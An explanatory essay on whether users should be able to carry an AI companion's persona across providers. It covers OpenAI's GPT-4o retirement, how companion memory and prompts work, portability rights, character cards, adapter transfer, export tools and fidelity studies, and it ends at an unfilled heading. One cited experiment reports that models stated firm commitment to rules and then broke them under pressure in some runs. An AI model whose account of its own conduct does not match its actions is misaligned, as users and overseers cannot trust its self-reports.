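# Should users have a right to carry an AI companion's persona across providers?

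## What AI companions are and what a right to move one would mean

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not the company behind it sold it as one. Its persona is the stable character that the user comes to recognise over weeks or years of conversation, with a name, a manner, a backstory and a way of relating to that user. The provider, the company that runs the service, can change or withdraw the software that the persona depends on, and some users would like to be able to take the persona elsewhere when that happens. The best-known case so far is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a language model that many people had come to know through ChatGPT, the company's general-purpose chatbot.

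### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the default model for most ChatGPT users. On 7 August 2025 the company launched its successor, GPT-5, and began removing GPT-4o and several other older models from its consumer apps the same day, with no transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that each old conversation would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Users protested during an OpenAI question-and-answer session on Reddit, and Willison quotes one who had relied on GPT-4o for "emotional nuance, roleplay" and creative work.

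On 8 August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and wrote that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date its return for all paid users to 12 August. Altman added that if OpenAI ever retired the model, it would give "plenty of notice".

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Newer models now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, it said, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that petitioners disputed what that figure meant. They replied that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically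 for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. The share could still represent about 700,000 people, based on Willison's figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, though this estimate applies a daily share to a weekly total.

OpenAI retired the model on the date it had announced. Business and education customers could still use it until 3 April 2026 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has configured. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations continue on newer models. A user who reopened an old conversation after the retirement therefore found the same transcript with a different model writing the replies.

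After the retirement, other companies' software could still send requests to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which developers pay to use. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* on people who were trying to make their own replacements. OpenAI is ending API access too. Its *Deprecations* page gives 17 February 2026 as the shutdown date for the chat variant of GPT-4o and 23 October 2026 for the earliest version of the model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that the two later versions would shut down on 14 January 2027.

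### How a companion works

A companion's replies come from a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training, determine how likely each continuation is. Ordinary conversation does not change the weights, and the same weights typically serve many users at once. Most of what distinguishes one person's companion from another's therefore has to be supplied to the model as text.

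The service assembles that text anew for every message. It starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might give the character's name and tell the model to be playful or reserved. It then adds notes from stored memory, such as the user's job or the anniversary of the first conversation, as much of the recent chat history as will fit, and the new message. The model generates a reply from this text. The provider may filter the reply before showing it, and then saves the exchange. For the next message, the model again has only the newly assembled text to work from.

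Each of these steps gives the provider a way to alter the companion. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of its GPT-5.2 Instant model to make the default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The provider can also change which model answers. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was directing sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models it considered better suited to them. 量子位 reported that users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was replying and started a petition against the substitution.

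A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In August 2025, OpenAI set the window for GPT-5 Thinking at 196,000 tokens, or roughly 147,000 English words. A user and a companion who together write 5,000 words a day would fill it in about a month. After that, older text reaches the model only if the service has stored it and includes it again. Since October 2025, ChatGPT has automatically ranked saved memories by how recent they are and how often the user returns to the topic, and moved lower-ranked ones into the background. Users can override the ranking or turn it off, but by default it determines much of what the companion appears to remember.

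Engineers use the word "harness" for everything around the model, including its memory, tools, filters and permissions. OpenAI makes both the model and the harness for ChatGPT. The maker of a smaller companion app may build only the harness and rent the model, and its users then depend on two companies. An app that still runs on rented GPT-4o will need a different model by mid-January 2027, whatever its owners or users prefer.

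### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Some AI products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold as companions. People also form the same sort of attachment to assistants advertised for work or general questions, as happened with GPT-4o. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which a provider had changed or ended users' companions, and found that expressions of anxiety and grief on Reddit rose after these events. Of the 19 platforms involved, 16 were dedicated systems, including three mental-health chatbots and a robot, and three were the general assistants ChatGPT, Meta AI and Pi. The search for documented disruptions was exploratory, so these counts don't show how many people use each kind.

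Data on how many people use AI companions are patchy. Do and colleagues cite about 3.5 million daily visitors to Character.AI in 2024 and more than 30 million registered Replika accounts, many of which may be dormant. Their search of Google Play found 152 apps that could serve for companionship, 79 of them with at least a million downloads, but that count includes general chat apps. Companionship on general assistants is even harder to measure, because a total for ChatGPT doesn't separate people who want company from those who use it for other things. Do and colleagues point to audits of ChatGPT conversations in which erotic and romantic role-play ranks near the top of observed uses. This suggests that the practice is common, but it doesn't show how many people engage in it.

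OpenAI expects some users to see its assistant as a type of companion. In October 2025 it added a section about these users to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to avoid language that could add to these users' isolation or emotional reliance. The overlap between general assistants and companion products affects how to draft a right to move a companion, because a rule that covered only products sold as companions would have left out GPT-4o.

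### Four forms of the claim

A right to carry a persona to another provider could require companies to let users download their data, to transfer it directly to the new provider, to accept and use data from another provider, or to keep the original model running or release it. These demands run roughly from lightest to heaviest. Much of the thinking about the first three comes from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that develops tools for moving personal data between online services.

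A right to download places a duty only on the current provider, which must give the user a copy of the data in a form that other software can read. The principles in DTI's *AI & Data Portability* extend this right to personal data used to customise a service. For a companion, that would presumably include saved memories and custom instructions as well as the chat history. Downloads of some kind are already common, and DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) mentions exports from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. There is less agreement on what a complete export would contain, since personal data might sit in the model, in the harness or in a separate store of context. DTI's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) leaves the question open. Having the file also doesn't guarantee that another service can use it. DTI's *The future of generative AI is personal* gives the example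 of an artist who has spent months tuning an image-making agent to her taste. She may be able to download her customisations but find that another company's system can't interpret them.

With direct transfer, the user doesn't have to handle the file. The current provider must send the data to another company on request, so it has to build a connection, confirm that the request is genuine and check that the recipient can be trusted with what may be years of intimate conversation. The receiving company also has to cooperate, though a right of this form would not by itself compel it to. The amount of engineering work depends on the design. If every pair of services needs its own converter in each direction, *n* services need *n*(*n* − 1) converters. If each service converts to and from one shared format, they need 2*n*. For ten services, that is 20 converters instead of 90. The Data Transfer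 Project, the open-source code that DTI maintains, uses a shared format. In March 2026 DTI still described direct transfer as mostly "a work in progress".

A right to acceptance would place a duty on the new provider, which may never have dealt with the user before. On a modest reading, the provider must let users import their data and must make some use of it, such as turning old conversations into stored memories. Anthropic was already experimenting with memory transfers by March 2026. DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) suggests that AI could make importing easier than it has been for other software, because a system that can interpret data in any format doesn't need converters. A stricter reading would require the new provider to produce a persona that behaves like the old one. Someone would then have to define and measure how closely the two match, and decide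 how close is enough. DTI's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) doubts that key elements of a user's experience can be moved in this sense at all, because differences in model weights and training probably shape the experience far more than the user's own data does.

The last form of the claim concerns the model itself and is directed at the model's developer, which may not be the companion's provider. The campaign to save GPT-4o has produced several versions of this claim. A petition opened in April 2025 asks OpenAI to keep the model available in ChatGPT and the API, and 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on it by 11 October 2026. Another, from February 2026, asks the company to release the weights for non-commercial research, and it had 472 signatures. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called for release under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial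 use, or, failing that, a public promise that OpenAI would not delete the weights. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded.

These requests would place different demands on a developer. Keeping a model in service takes computing capacity and staff for as long as it runs, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's statement that the cost and complexity grow roughly in line with the number of models. Releasing the weights passes the running costs to whoever wants the model, but the developer gives up control over who uses it and for what. Storing the weights demands the least, but the user can't talk to the model in the meantime. Anthropic voluntarily committed, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments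 for Claude Opus 3*, about a model it retired in January 2026, lists "costs to users who value particular models" among the drawbacks of retirement. 量子位 reported that paying users could still access that model afterwards.

DTI's portability principles do not cover model weights. The omission shows how much this last demand differs from the other three, which are all about a user's data. Access to the original model would not guarantee access to that data. Someone who regained access to GPT-4o without their chat history and stored memory would be starting again with a model that had no record of them.

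### Legal rights, moral claims and product features

People use the word "right" loosely in this debate. A legal right is one that a user can enforce against a company that refuses. One example is Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which covers both downloads and direct transfers. Another is Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which, the European Commission explains, requires "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Act regulates, to give users and any third parties they authorise free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. Other providers have no such duty under that Act.

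A moral claim concerns what companies owe their users, regardless of what the law requires. The petitions for GPT-4o are moral claims. So are DTI's principles, which set out what AI services should do, though DTI does not campaign for particular bills.

A product feature is something a provider chooses to offer. Inflection, the company behind Pi, was turning towards business customers, VentureBeat reported, when it worked with DTI to let users export their conversations. Features can give users a lot, and for many they may matter more in practice than a statute, but the company can withdraw them. DTI welcomed Claude users still being able to export their raw data, but said it could not be certain this would continue.

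Voluntary promises about notice have the same weakness. Altman promised ChatGPT subscribers plenty of notice, but they got fifteen days. OpenAI's written policy for developers sets minimum notice at six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless there are safety or compliance concerns. Developers got three months' notice for the last two versions of GPT-4o.

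## What a persona consists of and which parts can be moved

When a provider announces a change, the user has limited time to save the companion and needs to know what there is to save. At least nine things shape how a companion answers. They are stored on different computers and have different authors, and only some are in a form that a user could take elsewhere.

Ana, an invented user, has talked with a companion in ChatGPT for three years. She wrote a page of instructions that gave it the name Milo, a past as a ship's cook and a dry sense of humour. Since then they have exchanged 40,000 messages of about 50 tokens each, for a total of about 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million English words. Ana now wants to move Milo to another service, and she would have to look for these layers.

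| Layer | Where it sits | Who wrote it | Form in which it could leave | Use to another service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's description | Account settings or a character card | The user, or another user who made the character | Plain text or a card file | High: any chat model can read it |
| Provider's system prompt | Provider's servers | The provider | Plain text, if the provider released it | Partial: some of it concerns the provider's own tools and rules |
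| Chat history | Provider's servers | The user and the model, in turn | JSON or HTML file | High as an archive, but a long one exceeds what a model can read at once |
| Stored memory | A store linked to the account | Mostly the service, from the user's words | List of short notes | High for facts, if the importer keeps them |
| Retrieval index | Provider's database | Software, from the chat history | Lists of numbers | Low, but a new service can build its own |
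| Adapter | Servers that run the model | Whoever trained it, usually the provider | Small file of weights | None on a different base model without conversion or new training |
| Base model weights | Developer's servers, or a public download | The model's developer | Very large file of weights | High, for a service with the hardware and permission |
| Voice and avatar | Provider's or a supplier's servers | Provider, supplier or user | Image, 3D model or speech model | Images move easily, voices only with compatible speech software |
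| Filters | Provider's servers, around the model | The provider | Rules or a small classifier | Low: the new service has its own |

### Instructions, history and memory

Ana can copy Milo's description because she wrote it. On services where users publish characters for one another, a person may be attached to a persona without ever having seen its text. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the companion service Character.AI, lists the fields a character's creator can fill in, including a name, a tagline, a greeting and a "definition", which holds the backstory and specific instructions on behaviour. The creator can keep the definition private, so another user could save every conversation with the character and still not have its definition.

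Ana doesn't have access to the provider's system prompt either, and she may not notice how much it contributes to Milo's persona. OpenAI's change to the prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant could have altered Milo's tone even though Ana's own instructions stayed the same. If she pastes those instructions into another service, they will be combined with a different company's system prompt, and Milo may sound different.

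Milo's memories come from the app around the model, and in ChatGPT they have several sources. OpenAI says the sources shown below a reply may include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected email, but that this list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Ana therefore can't tell from the screen alone everything that would have to move for Milo to answer as before.

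Stored memory also mixes what users declare with what the service infers about them. Ana might write that she is allergic to walnuts, and the service might conclude from a hundred conversations that she avoids conflict with her mother. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a workshop on portable memory, describes existing memory features as "product-defined and non-interoperable" and argues that any shared standard must keep declared and inferred statements apart. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) observes that nobody wrote the block of memories in Google's demonstration of its import tool, because software had assembled it from remarks scattered over months of chats. If the service has misjudged Ana, a faithful transfer will carry the mistake to the new provider. Whether data is declared or inferred also affects what the law lets her take.

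A retrieval index helps a service find old passages in a chat history. Software cuts the history into chunks, and a separate model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. When Ana mentions her sister, the software computes a vector for her message, compares it with the stored ones, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and gives the language model the closest passages. The comparison works only if the same model produced all the vectors, so Milo's index would be useless to a service that computes vectors with a different model. Ana loses little by leaving the index behind, since the new service can compute a fresh one from her chat history.

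Voice and avatar can matter a great deal to a user but have almost nothing to do with the language model. If Ana made a portrait of Milo, she can save the image. Milo's voice is one that ChatGPT offers its users. Even with a recording of it, another service would need a system for copying voices, and perhaps permission to copy this one, before it could speak new sentences in that voice.

Filters are easy to overlook because the user sees only the final reply. If a filter regularly replaces Milo's blunt answers with gentler ones, Ana may think Milo is tactful. That apparent tact could disappear under another company's filters, even if everything else moved intact.

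### Character cards

Hobbyists who role-play with language models wanted to share characters, so they built a format for moving the user-written part, called the character card. *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification* traces how they developed this format, now in its third version, before the AI industry began its own work on personas for software agents. A card is usually a PNG image. motioneffector's *File Formats*, the documentation for a library that reads and writes cards, explains that the text is stored in the image's metadata. An ordinary viewer shows only the character's portrait, while a compatible chat program reads the text. The text can also be stored in a plain JSON file or a ZIP bundle with the extension CHARX.

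Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) lists six fields in the original version: name, description, personality, scenario, first message and example messages. Later versions added more control over where and when text reaches the model. If Ana made a card for Milo, its main fields might look like this.

| Field | Milo's entry | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
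| `name` | Milo | With every request |
| `description` | Former ship's cook, lives above a bakery in Trieste, has known Ana for three years | With every request |
| `personality` | Dry, patient, nosy about food | With every request |
| `scenario` | A chat at the end of Ana's late shift | With every request |
| `first_mes` | An opening line about what's on the stove | Once, at the start of a chat |
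| `mes_example` | Two short exchanges in Milo's style | Until the chat history needs the space |
| `system_prompt` | Keep replies short and don't flatter | With every request, before the conversation |
| `post_history_instructions` | Don't end every reply with a question | With every request, after the conversation |
| `alternate_greetings` | Openings for a morning or a bad day | Only if Ana picks one |
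| `character_book` | A note about Ana's sister Iva | When a keyword such as "Iva" comes up |
| `creator_notes` | A reminder of which models suit Milo | Never: the note is for people |

The timing in the table's upper rows follows SillyTavern's *Character Design*, the manual of a widely used program for chatting with such characters. It advises putting all important facts in the description, because that field is always present. It also says that the first message sets the style, and that a short one can lead to short replies from then on. The manual warns that a 1,000-token card takes up half of a 2,048-token window, but that warning dates from much smaller models. The same card would take up about half of one per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's 196,000-token window.

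The character book, or lorebook, is the part of a card closest to stored memory. The program scans recent messages for keywords and inserts the matching entries into the prompt. SillyCard, a guide to the fields, describes settings for how far back to scan, how many tokens the entries may use in total and whether one entry can trigger another. Ana could have forty entries on her family, her work and the jokes she shares with Milo, and each would use tokens only when it was relevant. She would have to write them herself or get a model to draft them.

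Other programs can read a card's text but may treat it differently. According to SillyCard, scanning settings work differently from app to app. Airi's *Character settings*, the documentation for a program that runs AI companions, describes a version-three card with Airi's own extensions for configuring the model. Programs that don't recognize those extensions can't use them. However, the library documented in *File Formats* converts older cards to the newest structure as it reads them. motioneffector's *Character Cards* explains that this spares developers from handling each version separately.

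A card holds what somebody thought to write down, and Ana's original page leaves out most of what she and Milo have since become used to. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, suggests a way to fill the gap. It distils a persona card for each character from the story up to a chosen point. Besides traits and manner of speech, the cards cover relationships, skills the character lacks, things the character does not know, and dispositions of the form "when this happens, the character does that". The software includes the whole card word for word in every prompt. Ana could ask a model to distil Milo's transcript in the same way. She might learn that Milo changes the subject to food whenever she criticises herself, a habit that neither the original instructions nor a list of facts about Ana would record.

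### Adapters

An adapter shapes a persona by changing how the model computes, without adding text to the prompt. *LoRA* (2021), by Hu, Shen and colleagues, introduced the best-known kind. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers, and each matrix *W* turns an input vector *x* into an output *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A companion company could train such an adapter on dialogue in its house style and run it on top of a model it did not build.

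The file is small enough to move easily, but it contains only the adjustment and is useless without the model it adjusts. If another model's matrices are 5,120 numbers wide, the multiplication can't be carried out. The file would load into another model with matrices of the right size, but that model would probably give worse answers than it would without the adapter. This is because training determines what each position in a vector represents, and the result differs between models trained separately. An adjustment that made one model more playful would push the other in some arbitrary direction.

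The conversion would be exact if the second model were the first with its coordinates rotated, so that it held *Rx* wherever the first held *x*, and produced *Sy* wherever the first produced *y*. The right adapter would then be *S*(*BA*)*R*⁻¹, which anyone who knew *R* and *S* could compute. Real models aren't related this simply, but researchers have tried to approximate the conversion. *Cross-LoRA* (2025), by Xia, Liao and colleagues, finds the main directions in each model's matrices, fits a linear map between them and passes the adapter through it, with no training data. On multiple-choice reasoning tests, the converted adapters gave a relative improvement of up to 5.26% over the unadapted model.

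A second approach trains a new adapter to imitate the old one. In *Trans-LoRA* (2024), Wang, Ghosh and colleagues had a language model generate questions similar to the original training data, then trained the new adapter on the old, adapted model's answers. The new adapters mostly matched or beat the old ones, even between the Llama and Gemma families of models. This method requires running the old model, so the move would have to happen before that model is shut down. Moving to an updated version of the same base model is simpler, because further training tends to leave the internal layout largely intact. In *PortLLM* (2024), Khan, Li and colleagues added old adapters directly to updated models and got results close to those of fresh training.

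These experiments scored models on tasks such as reasoning and classification. An adapter could keep its full benefit on these tasks but lose a character's timing or sense of humour, so the results are weak evidence of how well a persona would transfer.

Most users have no adapter to move, because ordinary chatting doesn't produce one. Ana could make one from her archive. About half of its 40,000 messages are Milo's, and she could use those 20,000 replies to train an adapter for any model whose weights are public. If she later switched to another model, she would probably have to train a new adapter from the same transcript. Some companies' terms restrict training models on their systems' output, so she would need to check the terms first.

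### Export and import tools in late 2026

Exporting a chat transcript is now routine. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that free, Plus and Pro users can request a ZIP file from their settings. The file may take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Business and Enterprise workspaces don't have this option. Claude users also get a download link by email. Chats with Gemini, Google's assistant, are exported as an HTML file through Google's general download service, according to the University of Michigan's *Google* help page on exports.

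Meta offers its assistant's data in HTML or JSON and says the download link may take up to 30 days to arrive. That is twice the notice that GPT-4o's users had in 2026. Those users could still export their chats after the model was gone, but if a company shut down, users might lose their archives during such a wait. Meta also lets users send the data to an external service, once or on a repeating schedule, which comes close to direct transfer. Its instructions don't name which services can receive the data.

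Importing a transcript is harder. In March 2026, Google began letting people upload a ZIP of chats from another provider, search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits uploads to 5 GB per file and five files a day. The feature is for adults with personal accounts and is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. People in the EU have a legal right to take their data out of one service but cannot yet use this tool to put it into another. Google's privacy policy applies to imported chats, and the company uses them to improve its services, including by training models.

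*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also has a chat import. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is much more limited. According to its *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, users can attach the exported file to a new conversation, where ChatGPT can consult it. The old chats don't reappear in the sidebar, and custom instructions and memories don't transfer. Both accounts use the same models and software, and no file format needs translating, so the obstacle is that OpenAI hasn't built a full import feature.

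Users can move an assistant's memory by copy and paste. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that users give their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored or learned about them, word for word where possible. They paste the list into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Google's memory import works in much the same way. This method needs no cooperation from the old provider, but it relies on a language model to report its own records accurately. Anthropic's prompt ends with a question about whether the list is complete, but the model generates that answer too, so it could also be wrong.

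The information these prompts collect suits an assistant better than a companion. Anthropic's prompt covers the user's personal details, projects, tools, preferences and instructions on tone. Sanglaji's examples of what Gemini will learn are the user's interests, a sibling's name and where the user grew up. Almost all of this describes the user. Milo's invented childhood and favourite insults would transfer only under Anthropic's last heading, "any other stored context", and only if ChatGPT had saved them. Anthropic also warns that the import is experimental and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work* is a little broader and includes people and places in the user's life among the things Claude remembers.

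The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has tried to create a common format for transcripts. The work began with Inflection's Pi, as DTI's *An inflection point for personal AI portability* recounts. The resulting AI Conversation Schema covers messages, context and metadata, and DTI's *Open infrastructure* says the specification is open to anyone. With such a schema, a new service can identify who wrote each message and when, without guessing from the layout of another company's file. The schema is less useful for the rest of a persona. DTI wrote in September 2026 that a clean schema suits chat histories better than the data that customises an AI agent.

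Someone with a complete archive may not want to hand over all of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, built an open-source tool called Selective Memory to help users choose what to share. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own device and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations about subjects such as health, money or location. The user decides what to keep or redact and saves a clean file for the new service. CDT presents the tool as a demonstration to prompt AI companies to act. For now, users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. That could take weeks with a companion's history, because most of the conversations may be sensitive. DTI points to another local program, Fabric's context-use, which turns a full ChatGPT archive into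 background material for AI agents.

Users have also written their own instructions. One of the more thorough guides is *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, by Rob (SuddenFrosting951), who moved a companion named Lani from ChatGPT to Claude. He advises others to build the persona from files they control. They should copy saved memories from the settings page, sort them into instructions and facts, write summaries of important conversations, and load everything into a project on the new service. If the tone is off, they can add five to ten samples of the companion's old replies, of 200 to 400 words each, and ask the new model to imitate them.

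Rob also proposes a test to run before moving. The user turns off memory and chat history, loads only the companion's instructions and starts a new conversation. If the companion still sounds right, the history may not matter much, but if the replies turn generic, it does. Users know what they have switched off and may perceive a difference because of that, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But it takes little effort, and users can learn from it which layer of their companion most needs saving.

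Rob's results varied by service, even though Lani's files stayed much the same. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instructions so literally that Lani's occasional habits on GPT-4o became constant. After Rob uploaded 500 KB of text, xAI's Grok still invented answers to almost every question about the couple's past. Mistral's Le Chat mistook their dog for a cat. These are one person's impressions of models that have since been replaced, but they show why a successful upload doesn't guarantee that the new service can use the file.

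### What Ana can take of Milo

Ana can have most of Milo's text within a week. She can save her custom instructions and Milo's portrait in a few minutes. The export contains her chat history in a file named conversations.json, or in several numbered files if the history is large. Her 2 million tokens are about 8 MB of text, at roughly four characters per token, which is far below Google's limit even after the file's formatting multiplies the size.

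OpenAI says the ZIP contains chat history and "other relevant account data", which may not include a list of saved memories, so Ana should also copy them from her settings. The transcript may also contain traces of older memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained under the GDPR and donated to researchers, who located saved memories by looking for messages from an internal tool named "bio". If Ana's file has the same records, she can search for "bio" to see what ChatGPT noted about her and when.

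She can't obtain OpenAI's system prompt, its retrieval index, the model weights, the voice or the filters. Of these, a new provider could rebuild only the index from what she has.

Now suppose the new service accepts only a memory summary of 2,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the chat history. At 25 tokens each, the summary has room for 80 notes, or one for every 500 messages. Say Ana and Milo wrote 300 messages on the night her sister Iva was in hospital. Those 15,000 tokens might become "Ana's sister Iva had emergency surgery in March 2025; Ana was very worried." The note records the event but omits everything Milo wrote that night, including the joke about hospital soup that Ana still quotes.

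The 0.1% figure overstates the loss of facts, because much of any long chat is greetings, repetition and small talk, and 80 well-chosen notes could cover most of the important facts about Ana's life. The notes would preserve Milo's manner much less well, because it lies in the choice of words, which a summary replaces. Rob's writing samples would partly remedy this by showing the new model directly how Milo writes. Ten replies of 400 words come to about 5,300 tokens, less than 0.3% of the history.

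A service that accepts the whole archive can do better, although it still won't use all of it for each reply. A window of 196,000 tokens would hold at most the latest 3,920 messages, or about three and a half months of Ana's conversations. The service would have to search for anything older. If it retrieved 4,000 tokens of old text per reply, it would use 0.2% of the archive at a time, hardly more than the summary. But the passages would change with the subject, so when Ana mentioned Iva, the search could retrieve the original messages about the night at the hospital, including the mention of the soup.

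Ana's choice of service may depend on where she lives. In Toronto she could upload the ZIP to Gemini and continue her old chats there, but in Lisbon she would have to recreate Milo manually. She would use her instructions or a character card to describe the character, copy over notes of the facts, provide a page of samples to show the voice, and upload the transcript as searchable files.

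## Whether a moved persona is the same companion

Suppose Ana does all this, and a week later a new service answers her under Milo's name and makes the joke about hospital soup. She might say that she has moved Milo, or that she has replaced him with a good copy. The right description depends on what she wanted the export to preserve.

The move could preserve the record, meaning the transcript, notes and instructions. It could preserve Milo's behaviour, so that he answers much as he did before. Or it could preserve the companion itself, the particular Milo she has talked to for three years, if there is such a thing. The Substack writer amdarmonwrites argues in *Portability Is Not Resurrection* that people keep mistaking evidence for one of these for evidence of another. A complete archive shows that the archive moved, and a familiar tone shows that the new system can reproduce that tone,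 but neither shows that the same companion is still there.

A new model can also have the full record and still behave differently from the old one. A phrase may recur throughout Ana's archive with nothing to show whether it is a private joke or a sore point, so the new model could tease her about the wrong thing.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a persona on a new model behaves like the original. Measuring it requires a baseline, because language models generate words partly at random, and even the original would answer the same message differently each time. The hard part is deciding what counts as a difference between replies. Once that is settled, let *d*(old, new) be the average difference between the two versions' replies to the same messages, and *d*(old, old) the average difference between two runs of the original. The loss of fidelity from the move is then *d*(old,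 new) − *d*(old, old).

One option is to let the user decide with a blind test. Ana writes 20 messages, both versions answer each one, and a friend removes the labels. She then picks the reply she thinks is the old Milo's. If she were guessing, she would get 10 right on average and 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence that she can tell them apart. A lower score would be weaker evidence that she can't, because even if she could spot the old Milo 65% of the time, she would reach 15 in only about a quarter of such tests. She has to do the test before the old version shuts down.

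A questionnaire is easier to repeat. Researchers often use the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test for people, and compare the answers from before and after the move. But a model can give the same answers as before and still behave differently. Researchers can also score the persona's replies in conversation, by counting features such as sentence length or by having people or another model rate them. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) combines a Big Five questionnaire with scores for a persona's knowledge, its style and whether it stays in character. Average scores could miss the change if Milo made as many jokes as before but at the wrong moments.

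### Experiments on changed models

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a model swap, using a workplace assistant. The researchers gave three models the same persona, which treated rules as non-negotiable, and the same short file of memories, which recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. Each model answered 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from 12 regulated fields five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. After each choice, a follow-up message challenged the decision, and a separate model judged whether the final answer complied with the rules.

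With the persona loaded, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and replacing Gemma with DeepSeek lowered it by about 2.5. Both differences were larger than the variation between two runs of one model, but the DeepSeek result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no measurable difference.

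These shifts are small, and they concern rule-following, which is very different from Milo's sense of humour. Two other results matter more for companions. The persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two models, so the same text can change one model's behaviour and barely affect another's. (All three complied more than 90% of the time without it, which left little room for improvement.) And when the researchers asked beforehand how the assistant would handle pressure, every model's answer expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs where the model later broke them, so asking a moved companion whether it is still itself is a poor test. Kang and colleagues also told the models that their infrastructure had changed but their identity had not, which made no significant difference.

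Memory may be harder to move than it seems, even though it is plain text. Kang and colleagues summarise an experiment by Goyal and Ray that compared four memory formats when the model changed. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model came first. Companion services store much of their memory in such notes.

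Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results closer to companionship in *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*. They passed one persona through ten models over 183 rounds of conversation. Their software stored memories outside the model and supplied relevant ones, in date order, for each reply. They periodically cleared the conversation so a new model had to rely on this store, and they buried the useful material in 5.1 million characters of text from novels. They scored tone, forms of address, the persona's occupation, continuity of tasks and sensory details. In a nearly blind test, people also graded replies without knowing which model had written them, but these graders were not the persona's long-term partners.

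The large general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini, kept the persona fairly consistent. After a switch, a model could still date a meal of wontons to the previous day. The persona broke down on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and on MiniMAX-M2-Her, a role-play model that became theatrical and invented things. A user moving a companion might well have chosen the role-play model. But Zhao and colleagues tested only one persona, and the models took turns, so earlier models' mistakes carried over to later ones. The experiment shows that good memory software can preserve much of a persona across models, but it is less reliable as a ranking of those models.

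A fair comparison also has to allow for drift on an unchanged model. In *Persistent Personas?*, fidelity fell steadily over long dialogues on the same model, even though the dialogues fitted easily into the models' context windows. An audit by Venkit and colleagues, which Kang and colleagues cite, covered 2,008 long conversations with 27 personas and found no model that reliably kept a persona continuous. Consistency also depends on the setting. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) measured how similarly a persona behaved across three story-based games. For a "confident, decisive" persona, the average correlation was 0.73 on a LLaMA model and −0.15 on GPT-OSS. A persona that passes a test in one kind of conversation may fail in another, and this is much more likely on some models.

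### What users believe

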